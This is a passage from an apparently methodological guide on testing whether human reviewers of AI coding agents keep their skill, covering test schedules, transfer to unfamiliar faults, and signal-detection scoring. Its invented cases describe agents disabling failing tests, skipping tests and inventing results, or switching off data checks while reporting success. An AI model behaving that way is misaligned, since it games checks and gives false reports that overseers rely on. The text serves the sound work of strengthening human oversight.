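Everyone takes four tests in 18 months, and nobody goes more than a year without one. After week 6, the company gets a new result every six months, although the month 12 result covers only half the team.

The test in week 6 has a slightly different purpose here than at a company that has just introduced an assistant. These reviewers have already adjusted to their assistant, so their skill probably won't change much in six weeks. If the early group's average rises by 10 points, the most likely explanations are practice, easier cases or luck. The company will then know that a change of that size at month 6 may not reflect a change in skill.

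At month 6 the company compares each group with its own starting score. Suppose the late group has dropped by 9 points and the early group by 2. The extra test may have protected the early group by giving them practice, in which case the 9-point drop is the better estimate for reviewers who don't get that practice. But if changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference between two groups of ten would have to exceed about 9 points to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the 7-point difference here is only weak evidence. The company should report both results rather than a single average drop of 5.5 points, which could understate the decline for reviewers who don't take the extra test.

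Reviewers receive feedback after month 6, once all twenty have finished. The first half of the schedule therefore also serves as training, so an improvement at month 12 or 18 might be due only to the explanations. The company accepts this because it does not want to leave people unaware of their mistakes for 18 months to get a cleaner measurement.

The company also keeps a spare set of cases for major changes. If the supplier announces in month 8 that the assistant will start suggesting verdicts in month 10, the company moves the late group's test from month 12 to month 9, before the change. It then uses the spare cases to test the same ten people six weeks after the new version arrives.

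The company has no baseline for its present team, but it can still get one for future hires by training them to review without the assistant and testing them before they start using it.

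## Testing transfer to unfamiliar AI behavior

Suppose that in most of the invented company's faulty cases, an agent switches off failing tests and reports success. After a few rounds, a reviewer could pass by searching each record for the word "skip". She would find nearly all of these faults without checking whether the agent's work supports its report. But she would miss an agent that left the tests on, never ran them and made up the result. New cases of the same kind wouldn't reveal this weakness, because her search would work on them too.

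Overseers need a more general skill because the faults change. A developer may train an agent to stop switching off tests, and the new version may fail in some other way. An AI assistant is also most likely to catch the faults its developers already know about, so people have to catch the others. Gan and Gan describe a software change that puts some of the work outside the automated checker's validated range. The organization's policy is to have experienced staff review that work instead. Production may continue without a pause, since code can compile when a scanner has failed to analyze it. A good score on familiar faults would be weak evidence of how well the staff would review the work the checker doesn't cover.

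### Nine ways a case can be unfamiliar

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether people can apply what they learn to very different tasks. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, attribute the confusion to researchers comparing "apples and oranges". Two studies of far transfer may have changed entirely different things. Their taxonomy has nine dimensions, of which the first three concern what people transfer and the other six concern the setting. The examples here are invented:

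| Dimension | What can vary | Example for a code reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed procedure or a general principle | Counting the tests, or tracing each claim to the action behind it |
| Performance change | Speed, accuracy or approach | Faster verdicts, more correct ones, or a better way of searching |
| Memory demands | Whether people must think of the right method themselves | "Did the tests run?" or "Is this report true?" |
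| Knowledge domain | The subject | Payment software or survey statistics |
| Physical context | The place | The office or home |
| Temporal context | The time since learning | A day or a year |
| Functional context | The purpose | An exercise or a real release decision |
| Social context | Alone or with others | One reviewer or a pair |
| Modality | The form of the material | A written record or a video of the agent's screen |

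Time since learning is one of the dimensions, so a company that tests familiar cases in January and unfamiliar ones in July changes both the delay and the familiarity of the cases. It should test both kinds in the same session.

Testers can easily overlook a test's demands on memory. *Rethinking Transfer*, by Bransford and Schwartz, describes experiments by Gick and Holyoak in which people read how a general solved the problem of attacking a fortress, then received a problem about irradiation that they could solve by analogy. Many failed to make the connection unprompted. If a tester tells reviewers to look for invented test results, they no longer have to remember what to look for. The company's usual question avoids this because it names no particular fault.

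Barnett and Ceci conclude that estimating a single effect size for far transfer is misguided. They find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but nobody had tested the conditions that matter for many important questions. A company should therefore report a separate result for each kind of change instead of one transfer score.

### A graded set for the twenty reviewers

The invented company's familiar cases involve its usual agent switching off failing tests in a codebase the reviewers know. It adds four kinds of less familiar case:

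| What changes | Invented case | What a first failure here suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The codebase | The usual agent switches off failing tests in a warehouse program | Reviewers relied on details of one project, such as its normal number of tests |
| The model | A new agent disables tests by editing a settings file | Reviewers recognized the old agent's habits |
| The fault | An agent never runs the tests and reports an invented result | Reviewers knew particular faults but had no general way to check a claim |
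| The kind of work | An agent analyzing a survey switches off a check for impossible ages and reports clean data | Reviewers don't understand data analysis, or can't apply their method outside code |

Trattner suggests a similar scale for people who check online claims. Near cases resemble the practiced ones in subject and evidence, intermediate cases keep the subject but need a different kind of evidence, and far cases need the same strategy in another subject. On this scale, the new codebase and the new model are near cases, and the survey is a far case. The invented test result is intermediate because a test that never ran leaves nothing in the record, unlike a disabled test, which leaves a line that a reviewer can find.

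Suppose the reviewers catch 75% of the familiar faults, 74% of those in the new codebase, 72% of those from the new model, and 45% of the test results the AI made up. The company could let them review the new model's work as long as its faults are of the usual kind. It shouldn't count on them to notice a new kind of fault, and it might have a specialist recheck a sample of the records they approve.

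A failure on the survey cases is harder to interpret. *A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of psychology in education, explains that far transfer requires people to extract a principle from one setting and then recognize that it applies in another. Reviewers may fail at either stage, or they may not know what a sound survey analysis looks like. The company can test that knowledge with a few basic questions about data analysis. It should also include some survey cases in which the agent invents a result. If reviewers catch the disabled check but miss the invented result, the new fault is probably harder for them than the new subject.

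These steps won't be in the right order for everyone. A reviewer who used to be a statistician may find the survey easier than the warehouse program, so the company should record people's backgrounds before the test. It can leave out the survey cases if its agents only write code and it has no plans to change that.

Each step also needs sound cases, in case reviewers simply reject whatever looks strange.

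### How far learning carries over

Early evidence on transfer was discouraging. In a 1901 experiment that Bransford and Schwartz describe, Thorndike and Woodworth had people practice estimating the areas of rectangles, with feedback. The practice did little to improve their estimates for circles and triangles. More recently, *Transfer in Learning New Vocabulary* notes that even subtle changes to the material, the required response or the procedure can sharply reduce performance.

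Baggage screening is closer to an overseer's work. In an experiment that the University of Illinois publicized, people practiced finding knives in X-ray images of cluttered bags. Over five sessions they got better at recognizing knives but not at scanning the image, and they did worse when the researchers introduced unfamiliar objects. Kramer, one of the researchers, concluded that screeners have to "train relatively broadly" to improve overall. The reviewer who searches for "skip" has a similar problem, because she has learned to recognize one fault but not how to look for others.

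The largest body of numbers comes from research on practice tests. Pan and Rickard (2018), in *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, combined 192 effects from 122 experiments with 10,382 people. In a typical experiment, one group took a practice test on some material while another group restudied it, and both later took a test that differed from the practice test. On average, the tested group did better by d = 0.40, or four-tenths of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.31 to 0.50. The advantage depended heavily on what the later test required:

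| What the later test required | Advantage of practice testing (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling words from new, related cues | 0.61 | 0.25 to 0.97 |
| Answering in a different test format | 0.58 | 0.43 to 0.73 |
| Applying the material or drawing inferences | 0.32 | 0.09 to 0.56 |
| Solving problems | 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.65 |
| Recalling a different part of a practiced fact | 0.22 | −0.02 to 0.45 |
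| Recalling studied material that the practice test left out | 0.16 | −0.10 to 0.43 |

The problem-solving result combines two very different groups of studies. The advantage was about 0.6 for medical diagnosis and treatment but only 0.05 for problems that people had learned from worked examples. The practice and final tests in the medical studies used essentially the same scenarios and procedures, so those studies resemble the new-codebase cases far more than the invented test results. The medical figure is therefore less promising for overseers than it looks, even though overseers also diagnose faults.

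Pan and Rickard identified three conditions that made transfer more likely. The first was that the later test called for the same answer as the practice test, which added 0.35 to the expected advantage. Practicing a question about who sold Louisiana to Thomas Jefferson, for example, didn't help people recall what he had bought. The second was richer practice, such as detailed explanations after each answer or questions that made people think about the material more broadly, which added 0.22. The expected advantage was 0.21 with neither of these conditions and 0.78 with both. Third, people who scored higher on the practice test transferred more.

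The literature probably exaggerates these benefits, because studies that find no transfer are less likely to be published. When Pan and Rickard corrected for this, the advantage without either condition fell from 0.21 to about zero, while the two conditions mattered about as much as before. In 56 of 81 comparisons, practice testing also helped less on a changed test than on an identical one.

If the same pattern holds for reviewers, their scores should drop most when the fault changes. A disabled test has the same explanation in a new codebase as in a familiar one, but an invented result has a different explanation, even though the correct verdict is still "reject". This prediction is rough because much of the evidence concerns memory for words and facts, and the effect sizes compare practice testing with restudying rather than measuring what share of a skill survives a change of task.

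According to *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, Barnett and Ceci proposed that transfer is most likely when people apply a general principle to a specific task, when the old and new tasks have similar requirements, and when the new task demands little of their memory. Bransford and Schwartz add that many apparent failures of transfer occurred because people had never learned the original skill properly. The company should therefore first check how well reviewers handle familiar cases. A reviewer who catches only 40% of disabled tests has little skill to transfer, so her results on the survey would be uninformative.

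Researchers still disagree about when skills generalize. *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* attributes this partly to inconsistent definitions of context. Pan and Rickard, for instance, don't count a change of place or the passage of time as transfer, whereas Barnett and Ceci include both in their taxonomy. A company that reports "good transfer" should therefore say which conditions it changed.

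### Testing how quickly people learn

Bransford and Schwartz object to the usual transfer test, in which people must solve a new problem with no help and no chance to learn. They call this "sequestered problem solving", after juries that courts isolate from outside information. They consider it valid for studying full expertise but not sensitive enough to detect smaller gains. Their alternative, "preparation for future learning", measures how well people learn to solve a new kind of problem when they have resources such as texts, colleagues or feedback.

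In one of their studies, fifth graders and college students wrote plans to save bald eagles from extinction. Both groups did badly, and none of the college students mentioned the danger of baby eagles imprinting on the people who feed them. But when the researchers asked what the students would want to find out, the fifth graders mostly asked about individual eagles, such as how big they are. The college students were much more likely to ask about habitats and predators, which would have given them a better start on the research.

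A second study shows how a closed test can undervalue an activity. Some college students looked for patterns in simplified data from memory experiments, while others summarized a textbook chapter on the same experiments. After both groups heard the same lecture, those who had worked with the data were much better at predicting the results of a new experiment. Students who analyzed the data twice but heard no lecture did very poorly. Analyzing the data had prepared people to learn from the lecture, and a test given before the lecture would not have measured that.

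The company could adapt a geometry exercise that Bransford and Schwartz were developing, in which people chose the pizza that was the best value. Participants answered and rated their confidence, then chose how much help they wanted, from a dictionary of definitions to an interactive simulation, before trying similar problems. The researchers were most concerned about people who were confident but wrong, because these people saw no need to learn more.

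In the invented company's version, a reviewer first judges several survey records without help and rates her confidence. She can then open a glossary, a page on common faults in data analysis, and finally a sound record next to a faulty one. None of this material comes from an AI assistant, so the test still measures her judgment without AI help. After each form of help, she judges new records. The company notes how much help and time she needs to reach its required standard.

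Testing reviewers again after they receive the help material can reverse their ranking. Suppose one reviewer finds five of ten faults in the survey records before receiving the material and five of ten comparable faults afterwards, while another improves from three to eight. The first reviewer scores higher on the closed test, but the second would be the better choice for a team about to start reviewing data analyses. People may improve just by seeing more cases, so the company could check that the material caused the improvement by having some reviewers judge the same records without it.

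A learning test suits overseers who will have time to study a new agent before they approve its work and whose mistakes the company can undo, but not those who have to stop a harmful action the first time it occurs. Somebody must also understand the new fault well enough to write the learning material, so the test can't show whether reviewers would discover a fault that nobody has recognized. The closed test is better for that. Bransford and Schwartz suggest that a month-long learning test might predict success in a job better than a single closed test, but they leave this to future research.

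### Mistakes in reading the results

Unfamiliar cases can also be harder. Suppose the reviewers catch 75% of disabled tests and 50% of invented test results. The 25-point gap may have little to do with unfamiliarity. To check, the company can give both sets to colleagues who have experience with both faults. If these colleagues catch 80% and 60%, the second set is about 20 points harder for them, and unfamiliarity explains only about 5 of the 25 points. This estimate assumes that the extra difficulty affects both groups equally. Adjusting the cases until the reviewers themselves score equally on both sets would remove the effect the company wants to measure.

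A test may also contain too few kinds of fault. Twenty records with invented test results measure how well reviewers find invented test results, but show little about how well they find other new faults. Trattner similarly recommends using several distinct claims in each category, because repeated judgments of one claim don't add more claims. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of one new fault, 70% of another and 15% of a third. The average is 55%, but that wouldn't be a sensible prediction for a fourth. With room for only twenty faulty records, the company would learn more from five kinds of fault with four records each, even though the score for each kind would be rough. It should still present the result as covering only those five kinds. A National Academies chapter on training warns that training generally can't anticipate every circumstance people will meet, and neither can a test.

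A fault also stops being unfamiliar once reviewers have seen it, especially after the company explains it. The company can divide its unfamiliar faults into two sets before the first test. Half the reviewers judge the first set at the start and the second at month 6, and the other half do the reverse. Each reviewer then sees unfamiliar faults both times, and averaging the results of all twenty reviewers keeps a difference in difficulty between the sets from looking like a change over time.

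As with familiar cases, a low score on unfamiliar ones is evidence of skill decay only if there is a score from the start to compare it with. Most of the invented company's reviewers have never worked with surveys, so if they first judge the survey cases at month 6 and catch 30% of the faults, they may never have been able to catch more. Steady scores on familiar cases wouldn't rule out decay either, because reviewers could lose some of their general skill while staying good at a well-practiced task such as searching for disabled tests. The four-week news study tested people only on new items of the familiar kind, so it couldn't have detected such a loss. If the company didn't include unfamiliar cases in its first test, it can use the month 6 result as a baseline for later tests.

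## Scoring the test and deciding how many cases it needs

Percent correct can rank reviewers in the wrong order on the invented company's test. In the company's ordinary work, one task in ten is falsely reported as finished, so a reviewer who approves everything is right 90% of the time while catching no faults. The hit rate (the share of faults caught) is also misleading on its own, because a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100%.

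Careful reviewers can get misleading scores too. Consider two invented reviewers who are equally good at telling faulty records from sound ones. One rejects a record when she has moderate doubts, and the other only when he is nearly certain:

| | Faults caught | Sound records rejected | Correct on a test with half the records faulty | Correct at work, with one in ten faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
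| Readier to reject | 86% | 14% | 86% | 86% |
| Reluctant to reject | 50% | 2% | 74% | 93% |

The reluctant reviewer misses half the faults but scores a higher percentage at work. On the test, the other reviewer scores higher, although neither person's ability has changed.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separately measures how well people distinguish two kinds of case and how readily they give one of the answers. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that most simple scores mix the two, including the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Their example is factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because of a change in how readily they reject an item. Remedies for that change would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at seeing faults. Langer, Baum and Schlicker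 (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI.

### Calculating d′

Imagine that each record arouses a certain amount of suspicion in a reviewer. Faulty records arouse more on average, but some sound ones look odd and some faulty ones look fine, so the two bell curves overlap. The reviewer rejects any record whose suspicion exceeds her threshold. The measure d′ is the distance between the averages of the two curves, counted in standard deviations:

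d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. In most spreadsheets the function is NORM.S.INV.

Suppose a reviewer at the invented company catches 80% of the faults and rejects 10% of the sound records:

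d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

Her threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average sound record and 0.84 below the average faulty one, so her d′, the distance between the two averages, is 2.12. Someone who couldn't tell sound records from faulty ones would have a d′ of 0.

If six months later she catches 70% of the faults and still rejects 10% of the sound records, her d′ is 1.81. That is a fall of 0.32 before rounding. But suppose her false-alarm rate has also fallen, to 5.5%. Her d′ is then still 2.12, and she has only become more reluctant to reject. Testers can report the threshold separately as c:

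c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means reluctance to reject, and the invented reviewer's has risen from 0.22 to 0.54. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI systems acting as overseers, points out that a change in discrimination and a change in suspicion call for opposite responses. If she has lost skill, practice in finding faults would help. If she has become reluctant because colleagues complain about rejected work, her manager should deal with the complaints.

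The company still has to check the hit and false-alarm rates against its requirement, because reviewers with the same d′ can have different rates. A reviewer who exactly meets the requirement, catching 70% of faults and rejecting 10% of sound records, has a d′ of 1.81, but so does one who catches only 50% of faults and rejects 3.5% of sound records.

A perfect score needs an adjustment, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values* (Hautus, 1995) compared two common adjustments in simulations. The better one adds 0.5 each to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the counts of faulty and sound cases. The tester applies it to every reviewer's score, perfect or not. A reviewer who catches 40 faults out of 40 then has a hit rate of 40.5/41, or 98.8%. The adjustment slightly lowers ordinary scores (with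 40 cases of each kind, 2.12 becomes 2.04) but hardly changes the fall from the first test to the second.

### One reviewer's change and the team's change

A reviewer who took the same kind of test twice on the same day would get two different scores, because some cases happen to suit her and others don't. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices of the signal detection*, give the usual approximation, which dates from 1967:

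(standard error)² ≈ H(1 − H) ÷ [N₁ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) ÷ [N₂ φ(z(F))²]

H and F are the hit and false-alarm rates, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of faulty and sound cases, and φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. For the invented reviewer's first test, with 40 cases of each kind, the two parts are 0.051 and 0.073. They add up to 0.124, and the standard error is the square root of that, about 0.35.

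The second test has a standard error of about 0.34. Because both scores contain chance variation, the change between them has a larger one:

√(0.35² + 0.34²) ≈ 0.49

If her skill stayed the same, her score would still move by up to about 0.96 in either direction by luck 95% of the time. A fall of 0.32 is therefore no evidence that she has become worse. Her hit rate would have to drop from 80% to about 45%, with the same false-alarm rate, for the fall to exceed that range. Even then, the company should be careful about singling her out, because about one in twenty reviewers with unchanged skill will have a score change of more than 0.96 by luck.

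The average for the team of twenty reviewers is much more stable, because good and bad luck partly cancel. Its standard error is 0.49 divided by √20, or about 0.11. A fall of 0.32 in the average would be nearly three standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.53. The company could then say that the team had become worse, but not which reviewers had.

The same formula shows how many cases the company needs:

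| Cases of each kind in each test | Standard error, one reviewer's change | Standard error, team's average change | Chance of detecting a team fall of 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 53% |
| 40 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 82% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 98% |

Forty faulty and 40 sound cases per test is a reasonable choice for measuring the team as a whole. To have an 80% chance of detecting the same fall in one person, the company would need about 750 of each per test, which is more than anyone could read.

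Adding sound cases also makes scores more precise. Gan and Gan note that when the false-alarm rate is low, most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases. In their illustration, 100 cases of each kind give a standard error of 0.25, and raising the number of sound cases to 400 lowers it to 0.16. At the invented company, going from 40 to 120 sound cases would reduce the standard error of one reviewer's score from 0.35 to 0.27. The extra cases don't need planted errors, but someone must still verify them and reviewers must read them.

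These calculations assume, among other things, that each case is a separate piece of evidence. If ten of the cases come from one project and a reviewer misunderstands that project, she may get all ten wrong for the same reason. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a paper on testing how well people work with AI, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) recommend treating questions that share material as a single unit. They also cite research showing that people's scores on practical tests depend heavily on which tasks they happen to get. Eighty short records from many projects are therefore better than eighty from two.

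The formula is also less accurate for small tests. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, calculated the exact variation and found that the usual confidence interval works well from about 50 to 100 cases of each kind. With 32 of each and a true d′ of 2, the real standard error is about 10% larger than the formula gives. Suero and colleagues recommend Miller's method for calculating the standard error from test results. Both tests should also have the same number of cases, because d′ has a small bias that depends on that number. When Miller simulated equally skilled people who judged either 20 or 80 cases of each kind, the group with fewer cases scored significantly higher in 8.8% of the experiments, rather than the 2.5% expected by chance.

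The team's standard error of 0.11 covers only luck in how these twenty people did on the cases. To predict what would happen to similar reviewers it hasn't tested, the company must also allow for real differences in how much people change. A simple way is to divide the standard deviation of the twenty individual changes by √20. If the true changes had a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.16.

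The company should calculate d′ for each reviewer and then average, because pooling everyone's verdicts first can badly understate the team's ability. Suppose one reviewer has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and another has rates of 98% and 50%. Each has a d′ of about 2.1, but their pooled rates of 74% and 26% give a d′ of only 1.3.

### Giving half the team each set first

Averaging over twenty people doesn't remove an error that affects them all, such as one caused by a second case set that is harder than the first. Pilot testers can make the sets roughly equal in difficulty, but even a small remaining difference could be as large as the change the company is looking for.

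The company therefore swaps its two main case sets, A and B, between halves of the team, as it does with unfamiliar faults. Researchers call this counterbalancing. In this invented example, set B lowers everyone's d′ by 0.20 compared with set A, and real skill falls by 0.32:

| | Start | Month 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers, A then B | 2.22 (set A) | 1.70 (set B) | −0.52 |
| Ten reviewers, B then A | 2.02 (set B) | 1.90 (set A) | −0.12 |
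| Average | 2.12 | 1.80 | −0.32 |

The harder set makes the decline look larger in one group and smaller in the other, so the average of the two changes is correct. Half the gap between the changes is 0.20, which is the difference in difficulty between the sets. With real data this figure would be only an estimate, but the company can get it without extra testing.

The company should randomly assign which set each reviewer starts with. Ten reviewers are already in the group that takes an early retest at week 6, so the company splits that group and the late group separately, with five reviewers in each group starting with each set. The week 6 test uses cases from neither set.

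The method assumes that set B is harder than set A by the same amount both times. This assumption would fail if, for instance, set B's cases came from a project that reviewers worked on between the tests. Leaks are also more dangerous than in a design with entirely new cases, because half the team has already seen the set that the other half takes at month 6. When the company replaces sets A and B, it can link the new tests to the old ones through the few old cases it keeps in every round, as Peh and colleagues also recommend.

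### Scoring the assistant as well as the reviewers

The tests so far measure reviewers without the assistant. Gan and Gan propose also testing reviewers with the assistant and scoring the assistant alone, all on adjudicated cases. Comparing the three results shows how much the assistant could add and how much of that the reviewers use.

Their model treats the reviewer and the assistant as two sources of evidence. When the sources are independent and people combine them perfectly, the squares of d′ add up:

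(d′ together)² = (reviewer's d′)² + (assistant's d′)²

To score the assistant, the invented company counts each of its warning flags as a rejection. Chance decides which cases a reviewer judges with the assistant, and nobody sees a case twice. The results might look like this:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | d′ squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 4.5 |
| Assistant alone | 85% | 10% | 2.32 | 5.4 |
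| Together, as the model predicts | 97% | 10% | 3.14 | 9.9 |
| Together, as observed | 88% | 10% | 2.46 | 6.0 |

Reviewers and the assistant together catch 88% of the faults and miss 12%, but the model predicts that they could miss only 3%. A manager might still be satisfied with the combined result because it is better than either achieves alone.

Such a shortfall could have several causes. The reviewers and the assistant may notice the same faults and overlook the same ones, in which case they aren't independent and the prediction was too optimistic. Or reviewers may defer to the assistant and ignore what they could have seen themselves. Gan and Gan add that the formula assumes an assistant that gives a graded score. An on-or-off flag carries less information, which would account for part of the gap here.

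The faults that the assistant fails to flag can help show which reason applies, while the size of the shortfall can't. If reviewers catch 60% of these faults when working alone but only 25% when the assistant is on, they are probably deferring to it. If they catch 25% either way, they and the assistant share a weakness. This comparison needs many cases, since an assistant that catches 85% of 40 faults leaves only six to examine.

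The combined result can also be better than predicted. Gan and Gan take this as a sign that people and the assistant each make the other's evidence more useful. For example, an expert may understand a vague warning that would mean little to a beginner. In that case, the assistant's contribution should be larger for reviewers with a higher unaided d′.

The company should also compare reviewers' thresholds with and without the assistant. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI assistance usually measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, so they miss changes in how much evidence people want before they decide.

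The assistant itself is worth retesting on new cases from current work. If its d′ falls from 2.32 to 1.5, it may have started to miss faults because agents now do work it wasn't designed to check. Nothing would appear broken, because it would still produce summaries and flags.

### Estimating how fast skill fades

Repeated unaided scores can also provide an estimate of the survival rate in Gan and Gan's equation. Gan and Gan measure skill as the square of a person's unaided d′ minus the square of the d′ expected from someone untrained in the task. In their example, an untrained person has a d′ of 0.5, so they subtract 0.25.

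With the same baseline, the invented team's skill is 2.12² − 0.25 = 4.26 at the start and 1.81² − 0.25 = 3.01 at month 6, calculated from unrounded d′ values. If the reviewers had no practice or training in between, they kept 71% of their skill over the six months, or about 94% from each month to the next. This estimate is very uncertain, because chance variation in the two team averages alone makes anything from 54% to 87% plausible over six months, or a loss of 2% to 10% per month.

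But these reviewers kept working with the assistant, so the 71% combines what they lost with what practice restored. To separate the two, Gan and Gan would use a regression to predict each person's later score from their earlier score and their recorded unaided work and training. The weight on the earlier score is the survival rate between the two tests.

Luck distorts this estimate. A reviewer who is lucky in the first test will probably score lower in the second even if her skill hasn't changed, so the survival rate looks lower than it is. Gan and Gan correct for this by splitting the cases in the first test into two halves and scoring each separately. If practice is left out for simplicity, the calculation is:

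survival rate = covariance(later score, second half) ÷ covariance(first half, second half)

Covariance measures how strongly two scores rise and fall together across people. Luck on the first half of the cases is unrelated to luck on the second half or six months later, so on average it adds nothing to the numerator or denominator of the fraction.

Twenty reviewers are too few for this method to give a useful answer. In Gan and Gan's illustration, one person's squared d′ has a standard error of about 0.8 even with 100 cases of each kind, which is larger than the loss of 0.37 they would want to detect in one period. They suggest lengthening the gaps, adding cases or pooling results across people. A company with hundreds of reviewers could then use the survival rate to work out how much skill it must keep in reserve for when the assistant fails.

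### When faulty records vary more than sound ones

The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, which may well be wrong for agents' work records. Sound records tend to look alike, but faults can range from a glaring gap to a single changed number, so suspicion probably varies more among faulty records.

If so, d′ changes when a reviewer's threshold moves, even though her skill stays the same. Suppose the curve for faulty records is one and a half times as wide as the curve for sound ones. A reviewer catches 80% of faults and rejects 10% of sound records, then becomes readier to reject, so that she catches 89% of faults and rejects 25% of sound records. Her d′ falls from 2.12 to 1.92, and the company might conclude that she has lost skill.

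Unequal widths are common in other tasks. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, analyzed 11 datasets in which people reported whether they could see a target. The curve for trials with a target was on average about 1.4 to 1.5 times as wide as the curve for trials without one, so d′ was 29 to 36% higher than a measure that allows for the difference. It overstated people's ability most when they were reluctant to report seeing a target.

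Adding more cases doesn't solve this problem. In *Stop using d′ and start using da*, Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein simulated memory experiments comparing groups with equal ability but different thresholds. A valid measure should find a significant difference in about 5% of such comparisons. Common measures, including d′, found one much more often, and the rate rose to 100% with many people and many trials. A larger test can therefore make a company more certain that its overseers' judgment has declined when only their thresholds have changed.

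Both papers recommend dₐ, which divides the distance between the averages by a combined width:

dₐ = m ÷ √[(1 + s²) ÷ 2]

Here m is the distance between the averages and s is the width of the faulty curve, both measured in standard deviations of the sound curve. When s is 1, dₐ equals d′. For the reviewer who became more willing to reject, dₐ is 2.00 both times.

Accept-or-reject verdicts can't show whether the two curves are equally wide, as Stanislaw and Todorov explain, so the company has to ask reviewers how sure they are. It can then calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate counting only the most confident rejections, add the less confident rejections and calculate them again, and continue down the scale. Plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) for each step gives roughly a straight line if the curves are bell-shaped. A slope near 1 means the widths are similar, and a slope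 of 0.67 means the faulty curve is one and a half times as wide as the other. One reviewer's slope will be imprecise with 80 cases, but the average across twenty reviewers is more reliable. If that average is clearly below 1, the company should use dₐ for both tests.

Miyoshi and colleagues got similar results from response times, assuming that people answer faster when they are more certain. That probably wouldn't work as well here, because the time a reviewer spends on a record also depends on the record's length.

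### Confidence and time taken

If reviewers give their confidence as a probability, as Trattner recommends, the same answers can show whether they know how good their judgment is. A reviewer might say there is an 80% chance that a record is faulty. She is well calibrated if about 80% of the records she rates this way are faulty.

At the invented company, reviewers who catch 80% of faults and reject 10% of sound records are right 85% of the time on a test with equal numbers of each. If their catch rate falls to 70%, they are right 80% of the time. Suppose their average confidence in their verdicts started at 85%. If it has fallen to 80% by month 6, they have some idea that their judgment has weakened and may ask for a second opinion when they need one. If it is still 85%, they haven't noticed, which is more dangerous. The people who missed silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment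 were usually confident too.

Overconfidence in some verdicts can cancel out underconfidence in others in the average, so the company should also compare confidence with accuracy separately for verdicts that reviewers were very sure, fairly sure and unsure about. One reviewer won't give enough verdicts in each group, but the team gives 1,600 in total per test.

Calibration on the test may not match calibration at work, where faults are rarer. At the start, the reviewers' rejections are correct 89% of the time on the test, but only 47% of the time when one record in ten is faulty. Reviewers whose confidence is right for their daily work could therefore look underconfident in their rejections on the test, so the change between two tests with the same mix of cases is more informative than either result alone.

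The time reviewers take helps explain a change in d′, or reveal a problem when d′ stays the same. Suppose the team's d′ is still 2.12 at month 6, but reviewers now spend 30 minutes on each record instead of 20. They may not have the extra ten minutes at work. If d′ has instead fallen to 1.81 and reviewers spend only 12 minutes on each record, they may have tried less hard. The company could test this by giving them new cases and asking them to spend at least 20 minutes on each. A recovery to 2.12 would suggest they still had the skill.

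AI reviewers find more faults when they check longer. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked financial summaries containing planted errors and could look up a limited number of lines in the original statements. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all with nine. Human reviewers may gain more or less from extra time, so the company would have to measure this for its own team.

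The time a reviewer takes shouldn't count toward the score. Peh and colleagues record time but leave it out of the result, because someone who passes on an AI's output without reading it will always be the fastest. An unaided reviewer who approves every record after reading only the agent's closing report would have the same advantage.

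## Whether the scores mean what they seem to mean

At the start, working without the assistant, the invented company's reviewers caught 80% of the tasks falsely reported as finished and rejected 10% of the sound ones. Even if these scores were calculated correctly, the reviewers may not catch about 80% in ordinary work if the assistant stopped working. They may have read more carefully than usual because they knew it was a test. They may also have been unusually suspicious because half the test records were faulty.

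Psychologists use the word "validity" for how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a test score. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validity as an argument. The tester spells out each assumption between the answers and the conclusion, then looks for evidence on each one. *Validation of educational assessments* lists the kinds of evidence that can support each step. For the invented company, the main steps look like this:

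| Step | What it assumes | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| From answers to a score | A correct rejection means the reviewer found the fault | Reviewers can point to the lines behind their verdicts |
| From the score to a skill | The reviewer would do about as well on other cases of the same kind | Scores on two halves of the test agree |
| From the skill to live work | The reviewer would judge real records in the same way | Scores predict how many real faults people find |

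Well-built test cases help justify turning a reviewer's answers into a score, and a large, varied set of cases helps justify treating that score as a measure of skill. Neither shows how reviewers behave in live work, so the manager's conclusion is weakest on that point. Kane also includes the resulting decision in the argument, because a company could interpret a score correctly and still misuse it, for example by dismissing someone over one unlucky test.

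### Trying harder, or not trying

People may be more careful than usual when they know they are being scored. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Miyazaki in which people found a search target more often when a camera was recording them. But observation doesn't guarantee careful work. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most of the silent defects even though they wore glasses that recorded where they looked and a watch that recorded their heart rate.

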